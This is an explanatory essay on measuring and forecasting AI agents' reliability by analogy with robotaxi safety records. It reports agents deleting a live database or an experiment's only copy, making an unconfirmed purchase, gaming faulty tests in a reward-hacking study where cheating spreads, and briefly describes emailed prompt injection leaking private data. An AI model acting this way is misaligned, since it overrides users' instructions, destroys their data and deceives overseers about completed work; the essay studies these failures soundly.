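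- **Robustness** covers whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over the two years. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Some parts of reliability did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their chances of success more accurately. The models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently.

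The slow rise in the overall score doesn't mean that agents fail nearly as often as they did in 2024, because the score is not a failure rate. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 50%, its consistency would fall from 0.64 to zero, and would return to 0.64 only when the success rate reached 90%. The overall score also drops if an agent reaches the right answer by different routes on different runs, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who only wants a refund.

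The customer-service test had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Errors like these limit how high a reliability any test can measure. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores 99%, and its score doesn't distinguish it from an agent that fails one task in a hundred.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

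*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent consistency test, has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, which test the same skill with different names, layouts or details. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

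The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the 16-answer measure. The last column shows what they would have scored if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Family, 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
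| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries, so asking again hardly helped. It nearly always got the same small set of questions wrong. Other models made more errors that appeared in some runs but not others. Across all 18 models, consistent and inconsistent failures each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

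Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. This resembles every car in a fleet misreading the same sign. A company that has one model check another's work would therefore catch fewer errors than expected from their separate error rates.

These error rates don't reflect ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test group got wrong. The test group consisted of older models, which makes the exam somewhat less unfair to the newest ones. Grading errors matter little, since an audit found that only about 0.3% of all answers were marked wrong but might have been right.

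The exam also doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Four people attempted the first question in each family, and their individual answers were right 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of the four could answer. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 16-out-of-16 scores.

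People made most of their mistakes in logic and calculation, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Extra reasoning can correct calculation errors but does much less to correct misread images. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its 16-answer score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

### What happens after a mistake

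The constant-hazard model treats any failed step as fatal. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how often that is true in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each of 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

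Mistakes also came in clusters. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps therefore gives a poor estimate for the whole task, as it does for a car that misreads a barrier ten times a second. Recovery depended mostly on the task and the feedback available. Agents writing software often overlooked their mistakes but corrected them after seeing error messages and failed tests. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but failed to recover.

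Lee found a similar pattern in agents' choice of tools. After an agent used a tool that was rare in successful runs, its next choice was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half and were clearly different only by three quarters of the way through. Lee interprets this as agents gradually drifting off course, though an agent already in trouble may also try unusual tools because the usual ones haven't worked.

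As with driverless cars, checks around the model can make up for some of its errors. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find wrong steps and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. On a test of computer use, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, cutting failures almost in half and adding 0.27 nines. On a software test, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%, or 0.04 nines.

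Success rates also leave out harm an agent does while completing a task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, and the test counted the run as a success. Similarly, crash rates don't count a Waymo that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Why agents have no record like a fleet's

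All these results come from tests, and there is much less evidence from real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. This is closer to real use than a benchmark is, but it reflects one organisation's work and standards, and it doesn't give a failure rate that can be compared with collisions per mile.

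Reports of individual failures don't show how often agents fail. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that hardly anyone records how much work AI systems do, so a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate. They want public registries to list how many systems are in use, along with how many hours they work or how many times they use a tool. For Waymo, the number of crashes can be divided by the miles driven.

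AI agents also lack a common definition of failure. For self-driving cars, American regulators define a crash and require companies to report it, and crashes are usually easy to notice. An agent's wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months, and two managers may disagree about whether a mediocre report counts as a failure.

Even a complete count would often measure how an agent and a person perform together. Programmers usually review an assistant's code before using it, which keeps many of its mistakes from causing harm. This is like supervised driving, whereas the equivalent of a rider-only mile is a task whose result takes effect before anyone has looked at it. A useful record would have to count those tasks separately.

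Agents also change quickly, and one may get a new model, new tools and a new kind of work in the same month. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability applies only to the exact combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it, so changing any of them requires new tests. Waymo's software changes too, but its cars keep doing the same job on many of the same streets, so it is reasonable to pool their miles.

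A company could start by measuring one narrow and serious failure, such as deleting data without permission. By the rule of three, 3 million unattended tasks without such a deletion would show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in a million tasks. The company would also have to detect every such deletion, including those in runs that appeared to succeed, and find out how often human employees delete the wrong thing, to compare the two. For a widely used agent, this may be harder than reaching 3 million tasks.

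## What the driving record implies for forecasts about AI agents

Nobody has a record for AI agents like the one for self-driving fleets, so people who forecast agents' progress often reason from driving. Google's project took eleven years to reach its first public driverless service. If agents follow the same path, the ones that impress people today could still be many years from working unsupervised. Whether they follow it depends on how many of the obstacles that slowed self-driving cars also apply to agents.

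### What forecasters conclude from self-driving

In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said it would take about a decade before agents could do the work of an employee or an intern, partly because they lacked basic abilities, such as remembering what someone had told them or operating a computer well. Drawing on his years at Tesla, he also argued that errors in production software are as serious as errors in driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Agents that write such software therefore face the same march of nines. He arrived at the ten-year estimate by intuition, saying he had averaged his experience of 15 years of AI predictions and "it just feels like a decade to me."

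Karpathy changed his view of coding agents within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he concluded they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. By March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code himself, and in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). So he had underestimated how soon agents would become useful. But he still stresses the human's role, and *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that "you can't outsource your understanding." A programmer who directs agents and judges their work is like the driver of a supervised car, so Karpathy's experience is weak evidence about how soon agents can work unattended. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn the ten-year estimate.

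Patel raised a common objection with Karpathy, that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build reliable perception and some common sense almost from scratch. Language models now get much of this from pretraining, he argued, so putting an agent into a new job might be like launching a current robotaxi in a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy questioned how much pretraining provides, since the models still have many gaps.

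The driving record gives some support to both. Much of what Waymo's system learned carries over to new cities, since the company took about four years to expand to its second city and later opened four in a day. But its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes this November, even though its system includes a vision-language model trained with Gemini. Pretraining seems to help more with reaching a good demonstration than with removing the rare failures that remain.

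Earlier this year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason is that AI went from struggling with high school math competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Another is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, probably mostly because Anthropic uses AI in its research.

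This forecast doesn't assume that agents are already reliable at ordinary work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything, including video editing. The argument is that AI research, like mathematics, has results that a computer can check, so AI will get good at it early and then speed up everything else. Others think this will take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert through such a process before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

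Driving had little feedback of this kind, because a car that drives better doesn't design the next car. Mowshowitz made a similar point in reply to Karpathy in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, arguing that AI already speeds up AI research, so the next ten years are unlikely to resemble the last ten. If that's right, how long driving took is a poor guide to how long agents will take, even if agents need just as many nines of reliability.

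Christiano, who lost the bets on robotaxis in ten cities, argued in 2023 that people were generalising too much from the single example of driving. Driving is unusually dependent on vigilance. Most minutes are easy, and the driver's main job is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Most jobs aren't like that. A software engineer, for example, can think for an hour, write tests and recheck the result before anyone uses it. Christiano did accept that the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" is larger than it looks from outside, and expected to see the same gap throughout machine learning.

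Losing those bets made Christiano only slightly more cautious. In 2023 he put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at roughly 30%. His current estimate, given in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AI timelines, argued in late 2025 that if general AI were close, someone should already have solved self-driving, which is a much narrower problem. Deep learning still performs poorly in situations that rarely appear in its training data, and Tesla's enormous supply of driving data had not fixed this by then. Bouchard also expected AI companies' promises to fail as car executives' promises had.

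Some of that evidence is out of date. Bouchard doubted that Waymo had a promising path forward and saw no technical purpose in Tesla's robotaxi pilot. Waymo has since doubled its fleet, and Tesla has removed its safety monitors from many cars. The argument also assumes that AI will solve problems in order of how hard they seem to people. This autumn AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while robotaxis were still failing to recognise closed lanes that most drivers would notice. Christiano made this point in 2023. Evolution made people very good at perceiving and reacting quickly, so driving may be as hard for a machine as science is. Bouchard is right that an AI that can't drive wherever a person can isn't fully general, but that doesn't show how far away fully general AI is.

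### Where agents have it easier than cars

Karpathy is right that some software errors cost as much as a crash, but most office work isn't like that. An agent is worth using if its failures cost less on average than it saves, so

highest acceptable failure rate = saving per task ÷ cost per failure

Suppose an agent saves $20 a task. If a failure costs $50 to fix, the agent can fail 40% of the time and still break even. If a failure exposes a customer database and costs $10 million, it can fail only twice in a million tasks. The first job needs 0.4 nines of reliability and the second needs 5.7, which is about what human drivers achieve per mile if airbag crashes count as failures. Companies can therefore start with the first kind of job and move gradually towards the second. Robotaxi companies had no such low-stakes starting point, because almost any ride can kill someone.

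Christiano's point about checking is harder to quantify. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, its attempts are independent and a check catches every failure, then three attempts all fail only once in 8,000 tasks. Real agents gain much less from trying again because they tend to repeat their mistakes, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in *Humanity's First Exam*. A check helps most when it gives the agent new information, such as an error message or a total that doesn't match the bank's. Christiano's argument is therefore strong for programming and bookkeeping, but weak for tasks like market forecasting, where the evidence may arrive a year later.

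Many office mistakes, unlike crashes, are also reversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, for example. Reversibility reduces the harm from a failure and so raises the acceptable failure rate in the formula, but only if someone notices the failure in time. An agent can't take back a leaked password, and it may not be able to recover a payment to a fraudster. The company can limit these risks by letting the agent prepare payments but not send them, much as Waymo lets its cars use surface streets but not freeways.

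Agents also have the advantage of more computing power. A car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, which is why Waymo runs small student models in its cars. An agent can use the largest model in a data centre and let it reason for minutes. Karpathy roughly agreed when Patel raised this, but he expects computing power to limit agents somewhat too, because running millions of them would require an enormous amount of it. Extra reasoning also helps much less with visual questions than with mathematical ones, so it may do little for an agent that misreads a scanned form.

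Agents can also gather evidence faster than robotaxis. A thousand copies can work through a thousand old cases at once without endangering anyone, while a robotaxi fleet has to drive every mile on a real road. Karpathy granted that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." But this speed helps only if somebody has defined what counts as a failure and the unit of work to count failures against, and most office work still has neither definition.

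### Where agents have it harder

Karpathy pointed out that driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, and that general software engineering is much broader. Each kind of work has its own long tail of rare cases, and an agent that handles customers, spreadsheets and legal documents faces the rare cases of all three. A company can avoid many of these cases by giving the agent a single task, as Waymo did by starting in a small part of Phoenix. Breadth is therefore a good reason to expect a long wait for an agent that can replace any office worker, but a weak reason to expect a long wait for one that processes invoices.

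Narrowing an agent's task doesn't remove the problem of hostile users. Some people have put traffic cones on robotaxis to stop them, and Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for agents. People usually have to be on the street to attack a robotaxi, but anyone who can email an agent can send it instructions in the hope that it will obey them. Suppose one message in a million from ordinary customers makes the agent send out private data. An attacker can search for such a message and then send it to every copy of the agent, so failure rates measured on ordinary work put no upper limit on failure rates under attack.

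### Failures that training rewarded

Most of the robotaxi failures on record are mistakes, such as misreading a scene or applying the wrong rule. Some agent failures come instead from reward hacking. Developers often train agents by rewarding work that passes an automatic check, and an agent can learn to pass the check without doing the work. Reward hacking can happen in driving too, which is why the researchers who adapted a Boston driving model to Singapore penalised it for straying too far from human driving. But a car that gets a good simulation score this way will still crash on the road, while an agent that games its check may appear to have finished the work.

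*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether such cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

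Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. One likely reason is that they could see a working method in the record. The reviewer would presumably have caught most of the new cheats too, but with so many agents cheating, the team depended on it far more than the 7% cheating rate for lone agents would suggest.

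Cheating also passed between neighbours in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore prevent much of the spread.

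The figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid did not vary how the models were trained, so the experiments are evidence about how cheating spreads, not where it comes from.

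Even so, failures of this kind complicate a forecast because they are not independent, so a large number of successful tasks can be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a company runs its agents in teams of 20 that share a record, and once one agent cheats, the whole team does. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent tasks without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But if each agent does one task, those 3,000 tasks come from only 150 teams, which shows only that fewer than 2% of teams cheat.

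Agents may not cheat less as they become more capable. They make fewer mistakes, but they may also find more ways to pass a faulty check. Automated tests count undetected cheating as success, so a rising time horizon is weak evidence that cheating is falling. Forecasters should measure cheating separately by having someone inspect a sample of the work that passed.

### A forecast in steps

The method from the driving record can still produce a forecast for one narrow task. Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile suppliers' statements with its own accounts, which takes a clerk 30 minutes. The agent gets 95% of the reconciliations right, and the company wants 99.9%. The company and its costs are invented, but the doubling times and failure curves are measured.

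The company first has to define a failure, which here is any wrong entry that reaches the accounts unnoticed. Stopping to ask a clerk isn't a failure, but the company counts those stops separately, as California does with Waymo's. An entry the agent forced to balance counts as a failure even if the total is right.

To estimate its agent's current failure rate, the company runs the agent on 400 old statements. The agent gets 20 wrong, so the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The required rate depends on the cost of errors. If the agent saves $20 a statement and an unnoticed error costs $20,000 on average, the company breaks even at one unnoticed error in 1,000 statements.

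The next step converts this gap into doublings of the agent's time horizon. With a constant hazard rate, Ord's formula gives the factor by which the horizon has to grow:

ln(0.95) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 51

That takes log₂(51) ≈ 5.7 doublings. With the Weibull curve and *k* = 0.6, the factor is 51 raised to the power 1/0.6, or about 710, which takes 9.5 doublings.

The pace of doubling matters even more. METR's average doubling time of seven months from 2019 to 2025 is a reasonable middle case. The fast case halves this to 3.5 months, on the rough assumption that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic applies to time horizons everywhere. The slow case is the 20 months METR calculated for Tesla's supervised cars. The table's entries are the years until the agent reaches 99.9%.

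| How failures fall | Doublings needed | 3.5 months each | 7 months each | 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 9.5 | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 15.8 years |
| Constant hazard | 5.7 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 9.5 years |
| *k* = 1.6, from repeated runs | 3.5 | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |

If agents improve at Tesla's pace and the hazard rate is constant, the wait is close to the decade Karpathy predicted. At the pace METR measured for software tasks, it is about a third as long. Uncertainty about the present failure rate matters much less than the pace of improvement, since the difference between 3% and 8% is only about 1.5 doublings.

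The last row comes from a dispute about how to interpret the Weibull curve. Ord had pointed out that *k* can be below 1 because tasks differ in difficulty, even if the hazard rate never falls within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, simulated such tasks, and the Weibull fit gave a *k* of 0.53. Given some assumptions, running an agent several times on each task can separate the effect of differing difficulty from changes in the hazard rate within a task. By Zhao's conversion, published results from repeated runs of METR's tasks correspond to a *k* of about 1.6.

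If progress stretches the horizon by the same factor for every task, this forecast has failure rates falling faster when *k* is higher. Each doubling of the horizon divides a given task's failure rate by about 2^*k*, which is 1.5 when *k* is 0.6, 2 when it is 1 and 3 when it is 1.6.

The Weibull row also implies that an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time human work, to complete a half-hour task 99.9% of the time. That could be true of a random half-hour task from a varied test suite, but it is much less plausible for a single routine task that the agent already gets right 95% of the time.

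All three rows are uncertain. In Zhao's own experiments, two open models became less accurate on the first steps of a task when the whole task was twice as long. Task length can therefore affect performance from the start, which makes results from tasks of many lengths an unreliable basis for predicting performance at one length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the hazard rate accelerates during long runs, and recommends that companies measure reliability on their own tasks.

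Our company could do that by testing again after the horizon has doubled once. On 1,000 statements, today's agent would make about 50 errors. The new agent should make about 33 if the Weibull row is right, 25 if the hazard rate is constant, and 17 if *k* is 1.6. If it still makes 50, general progress isn't reducing errors on this task, and the company should discard the table. Until it has that result, the seven-month column is the most sensible starting point for a routine task with checkable answers. It gives a range of two to five and a half years.

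### Time to gather the proof

The company also has to show that the agent has reached 99.9%. This takes about 3,000 statements without a failure, by the rule of three. At 50 statements a day, that is 60 working days, or about three months. At ten a day, it is more than a year, and by then the company may have switched to a new model and need to start again.

An agent that is only just good enough, failing once in 1,000 tasks, will almost certainly not pass this test. It has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, compared with 74% for an agent that fails once in 10,000. The company can wait for the better agent, which takes another 3.3 doublings at a constant hazard rate, or run a longer test that allows some failures. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks has about an 80% chance of passing a test of 19,500 tasks with at most 12 failures. At 50 tasks a day, that test would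 take about a year and a half.

Testing an agent on old statements can shorten the time needed to prove its reliability, if the company knows the right answers and the old statements resemble the new ones. Robotaxi companies can also test on old cases in simulation, but in both fields old cases don't include whatever changes next year. Even so, proof is a much smaller obstacle for this work than for driving, where Waymo needed more than five years of driverless service to show a reduction in serious-injury crashes.

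### What checks and human review can save

The company doesn't have to wait for the agent alone to reach 99.9%. Waymo put its cars on the road with a validation layer and remote staff in addition to its learned models, and the company can do something similar. Suppose an automatic check catches 90% of the agent's errors but also wrongly flags 5% of its correct statements, and a clerk redoes every flagged statement. Of every 1,000 statements, the clerk redoes about 93, which takes 46 hours, and five errors still get through.

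The company can then add a second clerk who spends five minutes on each statement that passed the check and catches 80% of the remaining errors. One statement in 1,000 then goes out with an error, so the service reaches 99.9% today with an agent that is right 95% of the time. The table compares the arrangements, using seven-month doublings. The wait is the time until the whole service reaches 99.9%. The shorter figure assumes a constant hazard rate, and the longer one uses the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6.

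| Arrangement | Unnoticed errors per 1,000 | Clerks' hours per 1,000 | Wait for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 0 | 3.3–5.5 years |
| Agent and automatic check | 5 | 46 | 1.4–2.3 years |
| Agent, check and full review | 1 | 124 | None |
| Clerks alone | Unknown | 500 | – |

Full review removes the wait and still saves three quarters of the clerks' time. The saving depends on how quickly a person can check the work. If checking a statement took 25 minutes instead of five, the clerks would spend about 426 hours and the agent would save them hardly any time. Checking is often this slow in work such as legal research, where a careful reviewer has to read most of the documents the agent read.

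The calculation also assumes that the check and the reviewer miss different errors. If the errors that pass the check are the ones that look right, the reviewer may catch only 40% of them instead of 80%, and three errors per 1,000 get through. This problem can grow as the agent improves, because the obvious mistakes will disappear first. A check that catches 90% of errors today may catch a much smaller share of those that remain in two years.

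Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors. In this example, only about one in 180 of the statements they read contains an error, and people who watch a system that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, as IIHS notes about drivers supervising a car's automation. The company can measure this by adding known errors to the statements and counting how many the reviewers find, though that adds to their work.

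Asking for human help only when needed, as Waymo's cars do, is cheaper, but it leaves the service vulnerable when one problem triggers many requests at once. A company that expects to redo 93 statements in 1,000 will hire enough clerks for that. If a large supplier changes its forms and the check starts flagging half of all statements, the clerks will have more than five times their usual work, and the queue will grow as it did for Waymo's remote staff during San Francisco's power cut.
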